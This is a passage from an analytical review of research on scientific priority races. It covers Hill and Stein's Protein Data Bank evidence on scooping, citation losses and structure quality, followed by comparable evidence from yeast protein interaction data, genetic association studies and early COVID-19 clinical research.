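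The effects on careers are less certain than the effects on the paper. Hill and Stein found that later citations fell by 31 percent for scooped last authors, who usually head the laboratory. For first authors, who usually do most of the work and might be expected to suffer most, the fall was 13 percent, which could easily be chance. Ten years after the race, the average loss was only about 3 percent and again indistinguishable from zero, although this estimate relies on a smaller set of older races. Being scooped may well push some young scientists out of the field, but it doesn't clearly do lasting harm to the careers of those who stay.

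### Teams that learn they have lost before they finish

A team that learns earlier that it has been scooped can still change its project. Most deposits include a data collection date, so Hill and Stein could identify 1,778 teams that had done their X-ray experiment but had not deposited a structure when a rival's came out. They compared these teams with those scooped after depositing.

A team in this position could hurry, because its credit shrinks with every month of delay, or it could take longer and make the paper about something more. Hill and Stein illustrate the choice with a project that is worth ln(1 + m) after m years of work and costs 0.5 per year. With no news of a rival, the team should stop after one year, when the value of further work, 1/(1 + m), has fallen to 0.5. Now suppose that it learns at the start that somebody else has published, and that its credit decays by about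 10 percent a year from then on. It should choose m to maximise

e^(−0.1m) ln(1 + m) − cm

where c is the yearly cost. If the cost is still 0.5, the best choice is to stop after 0.70 years. But if the rival's paper makes the work easier and halves the cost, the team should continue for 1.58 years, longer than it had originally planned.

Most of the teams that carried on slowed down. They took 1.4 years longer from collecting their data to releasing a structure than teams scooped after depositing. Their papers more often covered several proteins, and their titles less often included "structure" and more often included "function", "mechanism" or "analysis". They also relied more on molecular replacement, a technique that solves a structure by using a similar, known one as a pattern. The scooped teams could therefore use the winner's structure in their own work, and other biologists learned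 more from their extra work than they would have from a duplicate.

Teams scooped before depositing received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners, compared with 21 percent fewer for teams scooped after depositing. The actual harm from an early scoop is surely greater, because teams that gave up before depositing anything do not appear in the PDB.

### When the better-known team loses

Rubin and Schneider argued, against the usual picture of the priority rule, that credit goes to whoever people have heard of. The protein races offer some support for this. Hill and Stein split laboratories into a better-known half and a lesser-known half, based on the citations each could expect given its past record and institution.

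| Winner | Loser | Winner's share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Better known | Lesser known | 65% |
| Equally well known | Equally well known | 55% |
| Lesser known | Better known | 46% |

When a lesser-known team scooped a better-known one, the better-known team still received 54 percent of the citations. Coming first raised a team's share about 5 points above an even split, while a difference in reputation changed the share by 9 or 10 points.

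Hill and Stein explain this with a model in which readers see only an imperfect sign of a paper's quality, s, and combine it with the average quality of the laboratory's work, α:

estimated quality = λs + (1 − λ)α

The less informative the sign, the smaller λ is and the more readers rely on reputation. They then give the first paper a bonus for priority and cite whichever paper they rate higher. A large enough difference in reputation can outweigh the bonus even if the two papers are equally good.

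The two teams' structures were about equally good on the PDB's measures. But those measures don't cover how well a paper explains what the structure means, and better-known laboratories may write better papers or give more talks about them. The citation shares therefore don't show how much of the advantage is unfair. They do suggest that an unknown team has less to gain from winning a race against a famous one than the priority rule implies.

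### What structural biologists believe

In September 2019 Hill and Stein wrote to 8,984 structural biologists and received 822 replies. They asked each respondent to imagine having just completed a very promising project and to estimate the chance that someone would scoop it before publication. They then asked what would happen to the respondent's own paper if a rival paper had appeared in *Science* and would receive 100 citations.

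This imaginary project was better than average and lost early in the review process, so the table also gives figures for the real races most like it.

| | All PDB projects | Most similar PDB projects | Scientists' average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of publishing if scooped | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost | 21% | 13.5% | 59% |
| Loser's share of citations | 44% | 46% | 29% |

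The expected loss from a late scoop is the chance of being scooped multiplied by the citations lost. The scientists' answers imply a loss of 16 percent of a paper's citations. The PDB records imply 0.6 percent, or 1.1 percent for the most similar projects, so the respondents overestimated the danger at least fourteenfold. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025).

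Some of this pessimism may be more reasonable than it looks. As in the other surveys, respondents may have counted rivals whose papers overlap only partly with their own, and the 9 percent who replied may worry more than most. Scientists may also care more about the journal than the citations, and the loss in journal standing can be serious. On average, the loser's journal was about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. In the most similar races, the drop was well over one standard deviation. Respondents expected a drop of nearly three standard deviations, so they were too pessimistic about journals as well.

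These beliefs matter because, as in Hill and Stein's model of racing, scientists decide when to stop work and publish based on what they expect to lose if scooped. They make that decision years before anyone can count the citations. A field with few races and mild penalties could therefore still produce rushed work if its members believed that races were common and the penalties severe.

Hill and Stein hope that their figures will reassure people, and up to a point they should. But 21 percent is the average loss for teams that had already finished when the rival's structure came out, so it does not measure the effect of slowing down. A scientist who is reassured and spends another six months on a project is more likely to finish well behind a rival, where the loss was closer to half. Still, most projects have no rival as they near completion.

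### How far the estimate carries

The 56–44 split comes from a field in which each question has one right answer. Once a protein's structure is public, a second paper on it mostly confirms the first. In economics, two papers on the same question usually differ in data and method, so Hill and Stein think the scooped paper may keep more of the credit. It may keep less in pure mathematics, because readers who have checked one correct proof have less use for another, whereas independently repeating an experiment makes its result more trustworthy.

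Structural biology has changed since 2017, when the data end. CSA Trust's *Milestone* (2025) quotes the archive's announcement that scientists had deposited more than 20,000 structures that year, partly because of advances in electron microscopy and AI modelling. Faster methods could let a beaten team finish sooner, but they could also bring more teams into each race.

The rules for claiming priority have changed too. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 percent of respondents said they rarely or never circulated a paper before a journal published it. wwPDB (2024) now counts a public preprint as a publication if it cites the structure's PDB identifier, and releases the structure when it finds such a preprint. A team whose paper is delayed by slow reviewers can therefore post it as a preprint and get the structure released before a rival's journal article appears.

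## Whether competition lowers quality: evidence from protein structures

Structural biologists have an exaggerated fear of being scooped, which gives them a reason to hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank to test whether these biologists do hurry and whether the quality of their structures suffers. They found that the worst structures were those of the proteins other scientists most wanted to know about. The pattern held in every check they ran, but it is harder to establish how much of it is due to competition.

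### How crystallographers solve a structure, and where they can hurry

A crystallographer first has to get many copies of a protein to line up in a crystal, through slow trial and error. A difference of one amino acid can determine whether a protein ever forms orderly crystals. Someone who already has usable crystals can keep adjusting the temperature or acidity to grow larger and more regular ones, or settle for the ones they have.

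The crystals then scatter an X-ray beam into a pattern of spots, which is more detailed if the crystals are better. From the pattern, the crystallographer maps the protein's electrons and builds a model of its atoms to fit the map. The crystallographer then calculates the pattern the model would produce, compares it with the real one and adjusts the model. This stage, called *refinement*, takes an experienced person from hours to weeks and ends when that person decides the fit is good enough.

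Researchers can therefore save time in two main ways. They can settle for mediocre crystals, which limits the detail in the data, and recovering that detail requires growing new crystals. They can also stop refinement early, which leaves errors in the model that anyone with the data can correct at a computer.

### Three scores for quality

Hill and Stein measured quality with three scores that the PDB either calculates or checks itself. One is *resolution*, the smallest distance that the X-ray pattern can distinguish, measured in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), so lower is better. Researchers can make out individual atoms below 1.5 Å, but only the general course of the chain above 4 Å. Resolution depends mostly on the crystals and the X-ray experiment.

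*R-free* measures how badly the finished model fits the data. The crystallographer sets aside about a tenth of the data, builds the model from the rest, and then tests it on the part set aside, so that a model cannot score well merely by fitting noise. A perfect model would score 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63. Poor resolution makes a good R-free harder to reach. One rule of thumb for structures at 2 Å or better is that R-free should be no higher than

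resolution/10 + 0.05

or 0.25 at 2 Å.

The last score is the percentage of *Ramachandran outliers*, amino acids whose bonds bend at angles that proteins rarely adopt. A few are real features of the protein, but most are mistakes in the model.

Hill and Stein put the three scores on a common scale, reversed them so that higher meant better, and combined them into one index. They measured differences in standard deviations, a common measure of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, a structure 0.7 standard deviations below average is worse than about three quarters of all structures.

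Scientists have little room to inflate these scores, because the PDB has run the same checking software on new and old entries. Some judgement remains, since crystallographers differ in where they cut off the faint outer part of the diffraction pattern, as Read and Kleywegt (2009) pointed out in *Case-controlled structure validation*. A larger limitation is that the scores cover only the structure. If a team skipped supporting experiments on what the protein does, its paper would be worse but would get the same scores.

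### Predicting which proteins would matter

To compare important proteins with unimportant ones, Hill and Stein needed a measure of potential that did not depend on how the project turned out. They used facts that a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from, the gene that codes for it and the number of papers that already discussed it. From more than 4,000 possible predictors, they selected a few dozen using LASSO, a statistical procedure that discards predictors that add little. They then used these to predict each paper's citation percentile over its first three years.

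The selected predictors mostly make sense. Hill and Stein estimate in their appendix that a protein's predicted rank rises by 7 percentile points if it comes from a human and by 0.19 for each earlier paper about it. For a paper published in 2010, a human protein with twenty earlier papers would have a predicted rank of about 56 if nothing else distinguished it, compared with about 29 for a protein of unknown function from an unremarkable organism with no earlier papers.

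The prediction explains a modest 18 percent of the variation in citation ranks, and scientists surely know things about a protein's prospects that the database does not record. But its advantage over actual citations is that it uses only information that existed before anyone solved the structure, so neither careless work nor winning a race could change how important a protein looks.

Hill and Stein started with 128,876 structures solved by X-ray crystallography. They kept only the first structure released for each protein, and only if it was the sole structure in its paper. They also dropped membrane proteins, which are exceptionally hard to crystallize, and structures with a missing score. That left 20,434 structures, of which 16,215 came from ordinary university and company laboratories and the rest from structural genomics groups.

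### Important proteins, worse structures

Among the ordinary laboratories, Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a priority race, against a base rate of about 6 percent. The time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, typically 1.8 years, was about two and a half months shorter for these proteins, and their structures were 0.7 standard deviations worse.

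The difference in resolution alone is roughly 0.3 Å. A specialist would notice this, but a structure at 2.3 Å instead of 2.0 Å is still good. Clancy discussed an earlier version of these results in *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?* and was somewhat reassured that scientists cut the time they spent from about 1.9 years to 1.7, rather than to half a year.

All three results match the predictions of Hill and Stein's model, in which important projects attract rivals and rivalry makes researchers hurry. But the same results would appear without any hurrying if important proteins happened to be harder to solve. For example, human proteins, or proteins that bind to RNA, might attract citations and also form poor crystals.

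### Are important proteins simply harder?

Hill and Stein tried several ways of ruling this out. The table shows how much each one changes the gap between high- and low-potential proteins.

| Comparison | Time saved on high-potential proteins | Loss of quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Same year of deposit | 2.4 months | 0.67 |
| Also adjusting for size | 2.3 months | 0.61 |
| Same year and head of laboratory | 1.5 months | 0.49 |
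| Same year and journal | not estimated | 0.48 |
| Relative to structural genomics groups | 4.3 months | 0.39 |

Large proteins are harder to crystallize and to model, so Hill and Stein adjusted for weight, number of atoms and number of amino acids. Adding these measures of size tripled the share of the variation in quality that they could explain, from 7 to 21 percent. But the quality gap between important and unimportant proteins shrank by only a tenth, because the important ones were not much larger. This makes it less likely that unmeasured difficulty explains the gap, but doesn't rule it out, because proteins can also be floppy or unstable, and the database has no measure of that.

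To check whether the lower quality arose because careless scientists choose important proteins, Hill and Stein compared structures from the same laboratory head, whom they identified as the last author. A given head's important structures were still about half a standard deviation worse than their unimportant ones. The estimated time saved on important structures fell to a month and a half, with an uncertainty range from more than three months saved to slightly more time spent. This comparison best separates the effect of the project from that of the scientist, and it gives good evidence that quality falls but only weak evidence that scientists work faster.

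That weakens an argument made by the legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, who reviewed the working paper for Jotwell in 2021. She pointed out that harder proteins should take longer, yet scientists finish important proteins sooner. The argument has some force even with a smaller effect on speed. But laboratories also put slightly more people on important proteins, and they may set aside the data for a less interesting one for months. An important protein could therefore be harder to solve and still be finished first.

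### Structural genomics groups

The most persuasive comparison uses scientists who had less to gain from being first. Since the early 2000s, governments have funded structural genomics groups to solve a wide range of proteins, so that later scientists would have a related structure to start from. The US National Institutes of Health funded such groups through the Protein Structure Initiative. Structural genomics groups have deposited nearly 15,000 structures. In Hill and Stein's sample, 19 percent of the structures from these groups had a published paper, compared with 83 percent of those from other laboratories.

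If important proteins are harder, they should be harder for everyone. The structural genomics groups would then show the same decline in quality as potential rises, and any extra decline elsewhere would be due to something else, such as the fear of rivals. Hill and Stein estimated

quality = α + βP + λN + δ(P × N)

where P is potential and N is 1 for an ordinary laboratory and 0 for a structural genomics group. They also adjusted for the year. The number of interest is δ, which measures how much more steeply quality falls with potential in ordinary laboratories.

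| High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones | Structural genomics groups | Other laboratories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower | 0.39 |

Structural genomics groups and other laboratories produced structures of about equal quality for unimportant proteins. For important proteins, the structural genomics groups produced much better structures and took longer, while other laboratories took less time. Between unimportant and important proteins, quality fell by 0.39 standard deviations more in other laboratories than in structural genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute this difference, about three fifths of the total decline in other laboratories, to competition.

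They regard this figure as a lower bound. They see two possible reasons why quality also fell with potential in the structural genomics groups. Important proteins may be somewhat harder to solve in ways that size does not capture, in which case subtracting the groups' decline is correct. Or the groups may care a little about priority themselves, since they publish a fifth of their structures. In that case competition explains more than 0.39, and perhaps the whole 0.65.

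But 0.39 is a lower bound only if the hidden difficulty is the same for both kinds of scientist, and it may not be. Read and Kleywegt suggest that structural genomics groups may set stricter standards for continuing with a project. A group that wants broad coverage can drop a protein with poor crystals and take the next one on its list. University scientists who have spent three years on a particular receptor will probably publish whatever structure they get. Structural genomics groups would then have better structures of important proteins because they had left out the worst cases, even if nobody was racing. They also averaged 8.1 authors per structure, compared with 4.6, and a large specialized team may cope better with a difficult protein.

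I would therefore treat 0.39 as a reasonable central estimate and not as a minimum.

### Where the quality goes missing

The structural genomics groups worked faster than other laboratories and their structures were no worse, which is hard to explain if less time means worse work. They deposited half of their structures within about ten weeks of collecting the X-ray data, while the median for other laboratories was over a year. On average, the structural genomics groups were more than a year faster.

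Hill and Stein answer that the two groups do different work during that time. An ordinary laboratory is also writing the paper and doing any other experiments that go into it, whereas most structural genomics structures have no paper. This is a good answer, but it also makes the interval a poor measure of care. Refinement takes weeks at most, so a laboratory could cut two months from 1.8 years by writing faster, without changing its work on the structure. The extra time that structural genomics groups spent on important proteins may also have gone into writing, if those were the proteins they chose to publish papers on.

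The interval also starts only on the day of the X-ray experiment, by which time the crystals have largely determined the resolution. If haste caused the loss of resolution, it must have done so earlier, when scientists were growing the crystals, and the PDB does not record how long that took. Hill and Stein acknowledge this gap and interpret their timing results more cautiously than their quality results.

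The scores suggest that the crystals may explain the lower quality. Resolution was about 0.3 Å worse for high-potential proteins. By the rule of thumb above, that alone would raise R-free by about 0.03, slightly more than the actual difference. This rough calculation gives no sign that scientists refined these structures less carefully than their data allowed.

Read and Kleywegt's results fit this reading. They borrowed a method from medicine, matching each structure with a control of similar resolution, size and year of deposit, and found little difference in quality between structural genomics structures and others. Matching on resolution removes from the comparison any harm done at the crystal stage, so this result does not contradict Hill and Stein. It leaves two possibilities: either scientists in a race settle for worse crystals, or important proteins form worse crystals whoever is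 working on them.

### Prestigious journals and poor structures

Crystallographers noticed something similar years before economists did. In *Quality of protein crystal structures*, Brown and Ramaswamy (2007) adjusted for resolution, size, novelty and date, and found a larger share of poor structures in general-science journals than elsewhere. They also found that structural genomics groups did better than average. Their explanations for the journal difference included competition for space in the top journals and reviewers at general journals knowing less about crystallography.

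Read and Kleywegt disputed Brown and Ramaswamy's finding that the quality of a protein structure is linked to the standing of the journal that published it. Brown and Ramaswamy had assumed that quality varies linearly with resolution. It doesn't, so their adjustment for resolution is inaccurate for structures with unusually good or bad resolution. Using matched controls, Read and Kleywegt found hardly any link.

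*On the evolution of the quality of macromolecular models in the PDB* (Brzezinski, Dauter and colleagues, 2020) ranked journals by the quality of their structures, using 141,154 structures. Each was scored against others of similar resolution that were in the archive when it was deposited. The negative link between journal prestige and quality had faded over time and no longer held. The paper still lists haste among the common causes of poor structures, along with lack of training and supervision.

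Journal rank is a poor measure of competition because it also reflects editors' preferences and how well reviewers check. Hill and Stein found that important proteins had worse structures even within the same journal, so lax reviewing at the top journals cannot fully explain the lower quality. But the link between journal rank and quality has faded, and Hill and Stein estimated a single slope for structures from 1993 to 2018. If journals and the PDB have become better at catching errors, the quality gap for important proteins may now be smaller than that average.

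### Structures that really had a rival

Hill and Stein ran the most direct test, comparing structures that were in a race with structures that were not, adjusting for size and year. Teams in a race deposited their structures about five months sooner, and those structures were 0.018 standard deviations worse, with a standard error of 0.028. The difference in quality is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from 0.07 standard deviations worse to 0.04 better.

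Part of the five-month difference comes from how the sample was selected. It contains only the first structure released for each protein, so every raced structure in it came from the team that won, and winners tend to be quick.

Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the races they think they are in, and that actual races are a noisy measure of these. A scientist who fears a rival will hurry even if the rival's crystals never grow, while another may be in a race without suspecting it and not hurry at all. Comparing projects by whether they were actually in a race would therefore understate the effect of fear.

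One can work out by how much. Suppose that quality changes by β as the chance of a race, p, goes from 0 to 1, and that scientists know p but not whether a rival will actually finish. The simple comparison between raced and unraced structures would then give, on average,

β Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

where Var(p) is the variance of p across proteins and p̄ is its average, here 0.077. If most proteins have nearly the same chance of a race, the fraction is tiny and even a large effect will almost vanish.

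To deal with the noise, Hill and Stein used an *instrumental variable*, a factor that changes the chance of a rival but should not affect quality in any other way. They tried the five most common species in their sample and kept humans, the only one that clearly predicted races. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, presumably because they matter for medicine. Their structures were also about 0.23 standard deviations worse and took two months less. Dividing 0.23 by 0.033 gives an estimated drop in quality of about 7 standard deviations when the chance of a race goes from zero to certainty.

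That number is not a realistic estimate, because the same method implies that the certainty of a race would shorten a project by more than five years, when the average project took less than two. Hill and Stein acknowledge that the comparison is extreme and that nothing in the data comes close to it. The actual finding is a gap of 0.23 between human and other proteins, which the method assumes is due entirely to competition. Human proteins in the sample were slightly smaller than the others, so size does not explain the gap, but they may be harder to produce or crystallize for other reasons.

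When Hill and Stein used potential as the instrument instead, the estimated effect was nearly 16 standard deviations. They think the relationship may not be linear, which could explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy could also mean that potential affects quality in some way other than through competition.

By the formula, an effect of 7 is compatible with the near-zero result if the chance of a race varied only as much as potential predicts. Its standard deviation would then be about 1.5 percentage points, and the simple comparison should show a loss of about 0.02, which is almost exactly what Hill and Stein found. If the standard deviation were 5 points, because scientists hear about rivals at conferences, the comparison should show a loss of 0.25, which the data clearly rule out.

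So their reply works, but only if scientists' fears have little to do with whether they actually have a rival, beyond what anyone could guess from the protein. This is quite believable, given how badly structural biologists misjudged the risk in Hill and Stein's earlier survey. It would mean that the damage comes from general anxiety about important proteins and not from particular rivals. If scientists do have a fair idea of who is working on what, the effect of competition must be far smaller than the instrumental estimate.

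### When a worse structure is too poor to use

A mediocre structure is often enough to give a biologist a general idea of how a protein works, but designing a drug to fit the protein requires a better one. Hill and Stein take their thresholds from a 2003 article on drug design by Amy Anderson, which recommends a resolution of 2.5 Å or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories missed the resolution threshold, and about 45 percent missed the R-free threshold.

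Racing causes only some of these failures. On important proteins, resolution worsened by roughly 0.2 Å more in ordinary laboratories than in structural genomics groups. That difference would push a structure from 2.4 Å to 2.6 Å, which is over the limit, but a structure at 2.0 Å would remain usable.

Hill and Stein also counted how many drugs target each protein and found that the number falls off near both thresholds, which suggests that the thresholds matter in practice. However, they used the best structure available for each protein, and companies have good reason to solve a protein's structure again once they are developing a drug for it. Drug projects therefore also lead to good structures, which could explain part of the pattern.

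### Later structures of the same protein

A poor first structure does less harm if a better one soon replaces it. Hill and Stein looked for later deposits of each protein and kept the best one. They compared the first and best later structures with an estimate of how good the first would have been if ordinary laboratories had behaved like structural genomics groups. For the most important proteins, the first structures fell short of this estimate by more than half a standard deviation. Quality also declined more steeply with a protein's potential in the first structures than in the estimate, and the best later structures closed about 75 percent of that difference in steepness.

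This is good news for anyone using the archive now, but it is weaker evidence that scientists set out to repair rushed work, because the best of several attempts will usually be better than the first by chance alone. If five teams solve a protein's structure with equal care, the best result will on average be more than one standard deviation above a typical attempt. Important proteins attract more attempts, so their best structures would improve most even if nobody were trying to fix earlier work.

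Where a better structure appeared, on average it came 3.1 years after the first, and the best one came after 4.1 years.

Whether a rough first version is wasteful depends on how much of it the next team can use. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species in 1960. If he had rushed out a survey of half the species a year earlier, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. A protein structure based on poor crystals can't be extended in this way. Suppose a team could get a structure at 2.5 Å in a year but stops after six months with one at 3.0 Å. Anyone who wants 2.5 Å must start almost from the beginning and work for the full year, so reaching it takes the field eighteen months of work instead of twelve.

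### The bill for repeating the work

Hill and Stein turned this argument into a cost. Call the cost of the rushed structure c₁, the cost of the later one c₂ and the cost of doing it carefully the first time c*. Racing then wastes

c₁ + c₂ − c*

If a careful repeat (c₂) costs as much as a careful first attempt (c*), the two cancel, and the waste is the cost of the rushed structure (c₁). They estimated this cost at $120,000 in 2024 dollars, based on a report for the PDB on the cost of replicating the archive. Other published estimates are mostly higher. They then multiplied this cost by the number of repeat structures, using four definitions of a repeat.

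| What counts as a repeat | Structures | Cost at $120,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Any structure with no new component | 54,816 | $6.6 billion |
| The same, leaving out structures from races | 54,172 | $6.5 billion |
| Also better than the first in at least one component | 20,420 | $2.5 billion |
| Also better than the first in every component | 18,963 | $2.3 billion |

If the price varies from $80,000 to $160,000, the range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. Hill and Stein offer the figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

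Even so, the estimate rests on the assumption that scientists repeated these structures because the first team had rushed, and there is little evidence for that. A structure counts as a repeat if its amino acid sequence matches a known one, whatever the reason for the work. This includes a company solving a known protein again to see how a new drug attaches to it, even though the company would have needed that structure however good the first one was. At the upper end, the estimate implies that nobody would ever have solved a known protein again if the first team had taken its time.

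The numbers in the table support the same conclusion. Of the 54,172 repeats outside races, only 38 percent were better than the original in even one component, or 43 percent using the appendix's slightly higher count of improved structures. If people had repeated structures without trying to improve them, about half should have come out better by chance. Hill and Stein suggest that some of the others were failed attempts at improvement, and some no doubt were. But repeats that beat the originals less than half the time do not look like a general effort to improve them.

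Counting only the improved structures is more reasonable, but techniques improved too. Brzezinski and colleagues found that the quality of new structures rose substantially in the decade before 2020, and they credit better X-ray sources, software and standards of checking. A structure from 2015 would often be better than one from 2005 even if the earlier team had not rushed. Some improvements are also inexpensive. Read and Kleywegt cite work showing that an automated procedure can improve the average model from the existing data, without new crystals. Hill and Stein concede that a repeat may cost less than a first attempt, because the earlier structure gives the second team a starting point.

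A better estimate would subtract the repeats that would have happened without racing, for instance by checking how often scientists redo structures from the structural genomics groups. Until that is done, the share caused by racing is a guess. If racing caused a quarter of the 20,420 repeats that were better in some component, the cost at $120,000 each would be about $0.6 billion over nearly half a century.

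Hill and Stein count the financial cost of racing but leave out the delay to other research. If their estimates are right, racing brought the first structure of an important protein two to four months sooner, which helped biologists who needed only its general shape. But drug designers who needed a better structure may have waited years for it.

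## Evidence from other fields

Few fields have quality scores like those of the Protein Data Bank. Researchers elsewhere have judged quality by whether a later experiment confirms a claim, or by how a paper scores on a checklist of good methods. They have also seldom known which teams had rivals. Most have instead compared popular topics with neglected ones, or urgent work with ordinary work, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference in quality comes from racing.

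### Much-studied yeast proteins

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, tested whether published claims about which proteins interact are less reliable when the proteins are popular. Two proteins interact when one attaches to or acts on the other. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann used a text-mining program to collect more than 60,000 statements about interactions between yeast proteins from the titles and abstracts of papers, covering about 30,000 different pairs. They measured a protein's popularity by how often it appears in the literature.

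To check the statements, they used four large experimental datasets from methods that test nearly all pairs of proteins at once. These methods make many mistakes, probably more than a careful small study, but their error rates do not depend on how famous a protein is. The datasets confirmed about 17 percent of the statements, when chance alone would have confirmed less than 1 percent. The other 83 percent were not all false, because the methods cannot detect some kinds of interaction, so the useful comparison is between the confirmation rates for popular and unpopular proteins.

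Popularity could do harm in two ways. Competition might tempt each team to massage its data until a positive result appears, which would make individual statements less reliable. Or many careful teams might test the same pair until one of them gets a positive result by luck, as in Ioannidis's argument about crowded fields. To tell these apart, Pfeiffer and Hoffmann fitted the equation

ln[w / (1 − w)] = a + b ln(P₁P₂)

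where w is the probability that the large experiments confirm a claim, and P₁ and P₂ are the popularity of the two proteins. They fitted it once with every statement counted separately, and once with each pair counted a single time, however many papers mentioned it. The table shows the confirmation rates that their estimates imply, taking popularity as a number of mentions.

| What is counted | Both proteins mentioned 10 times | Both proteins mentioned 100 times |
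|---|---|---|
| Every statement found by text mining | 18% | 17% |
| Every statement picked out by experts | 51% | 41% |
| Every text-mined pair, counted once | 17% | 7% |

The drop for individual text-mined statements is tiny, and it is statistically detectable only because there were so many of them. It is larger for the roughly 6,500 statements that experts selected by hand. The largest drop is in the last row, but carelessness is not needed to explain it. The yeast data therefore give only modest support to the idea that popularity makes scientists less careful, and much stronger support to the idea that it fills the literature with chance findings.

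A reader can correct for some of this by counting reports. The large experiments confirmed 8 percent of the pairs that appeared fewer than three times in the literature, but up to 40 percent of those that appeared more than fifty times. The count is only a rough guide because it includes papers that merely repeat a known fact in their abstracts. Actin and myosin, the most frequently mentioned pair, appeared in about a hundred statements, but a hundred teams are unlikely to have tested them independently.

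Pfeiffer and Hoffmann admit that they could not easily distinguish a false interaction from a true one of little importance. Biologists who study a protein for decades will find interactions that occur only under special conditions, and a large survey would miss them. Sambourg and Thierry-Mieg (2010) give some support for this concern in *New insights into protein-protein interaction data lead to increased estimates*. They found that the evidence for interactions of heavily studied yeast proteins comes less often from the two-hybrid test, a standard method for large surveys, and more often from complex experiments such as biochemical activity assays. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann saw the decline with popularity in every large-scale technique they tried, so the two-hybrid test alone does not explain it, but all of these techniques could miss a subtle interaction. Popularity is also different from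 rivalry, since a protein can be the subject of a thousand papers over thirty years without two teams ever racing to publish.

### First reports of disease genes

Geneticists looking for the causes of a common disease often compare how frequently a genetic variant occurs in patients and in healthy people. In 2005, Ioannidis and Trikalinos noticed that an extreme claim about a variant was often followed quickly by an equally extreme refutation. They called this the *Proteus phenomenon*, after the Greek god who kept changing shape. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* gives the example of a variant whose effect, as eventually estimated by combining studies, was substantially overestimated in the first publication and underestimated in the second.

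Pfeiffer, Bertram and Ioannidis (2011), in *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon for Multiple Datasets*, looked for selective reporting in 1,167 results on 102 genetic markers that might be linked to Alzheimer's disease. They couldn't count unpublished results directly, so they inferred them from gaps in the published ones. The results for a marker should scatter around its true effect in a bell-shaped curve. If there are fewer statistically weak results than the curve predicts, some have presumably gone unpublished. They let the true effect differ between markers but assumed that the same selection applied to all of them.

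Among results published in the same year as the first report on a marker, a weak result was 44 percent as likely to be published as a significant one, with an uncertainty range of 32 to 63 percent. For subsequent studies the figure was 84 percent, and the range included 100 percent, which would mean no bias. Among replications from the first two years after the initial report, a weak result that agreed in direction with the first one was 73 percent as likely to be published as a weak result that opposed it.

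If 100 teams are each the first to test a marker unrelated to the disease, about ten will get a significant result by chance at the threshold used in these models. If all ten publish, but only 44 percent of the other 90 do, a fifth of the published first reports will be false alarms, twice the proportion among all the studies. If the 84 percent rate for replications applied instead, the proportion would be 12 percent.

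This fits Ioannidis's point that refuting a prominent claim also earns credit, and it suggests that researchers can correct errors in a crowded topic within a few years. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* goes further and defends publishing mainly significant results. Its simulation assumes that researchers keep testing the consensus and trying to overturn it. This assumption may hold for a famous gene, but it fails for the many findings that nobody tries to repeat.

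The 44 percent may overstate the bias, because Pfeiffer and colleagues included only markers with results from at least four publications. Other teams are more likely to follow up a striking first report than a dull one, so dull first reports would be scarce in the sample even if journals had published all of them.

Racing is also only one possible reason for extreme first reports. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, thought that the pursuit of significant results was partly responsible for the reversal of such reports, but that the greatest threat may come from testing ideas that were unlikely to be true. Even a patient team with no rivals would publish false positives if it tested hundreds of implausible genes.

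### Medical research in the first months of COVID-19

In early 2020, thousands of medical researchers turned to COVID-19 at the same time and worked as fast as they could. Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, paired each of 539 COVID-19 papers from before mid-May 2020 with a paper of the same study design from the same journal in the previous year. The journals had accepted the COVID-19 papers after a median of 13 days, compared with 110 days for the earlier ones. Jung and colleagues then scored all the papers on standard checklists.

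| Kind of study | COVID-19 papers | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Case series (descriptions of a group of patients), out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies (groups followed over time), out of 8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies (patients compared with others), out of 8 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Studies of diagnostic tests with a low risk of bias | 23% | 45% |

Some of this gap was unavoidable. One of the five points for a case series is for following patients long enough, and 57 percent of the COVID-19 papers earned it, compared with 97 percent of the earlier ones. That item accounts for about two fifths of the difference in the case series scores, and nobody in April 2020 could have followed COVID-19 patients for a year. But the COVID-19 papers also did worse on items that would not have taken months longer. For example, 42 percent had selected their patients properly, compared with 62 percent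 of the earlier papers.

Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Following the science?*, compared COVID-19 papers with other papers from the same four leading medical journals and the same months. They rated 33 percent of the COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, compared with 73 percent of the others, and the gap remained after they adjusted for study design and journal. The typical COVID-19 paper had 96 participants, while the typical paper on another subject had 815. The journals had already retracted or seriously corrected seven of the 54 COVID-19 papers and none of the others, although far more people must have been checking the COVID-19 papers for mistakes. The raters could also see what each paper was about, so a belief that pandemic research was sloppy might have influenced their scores.

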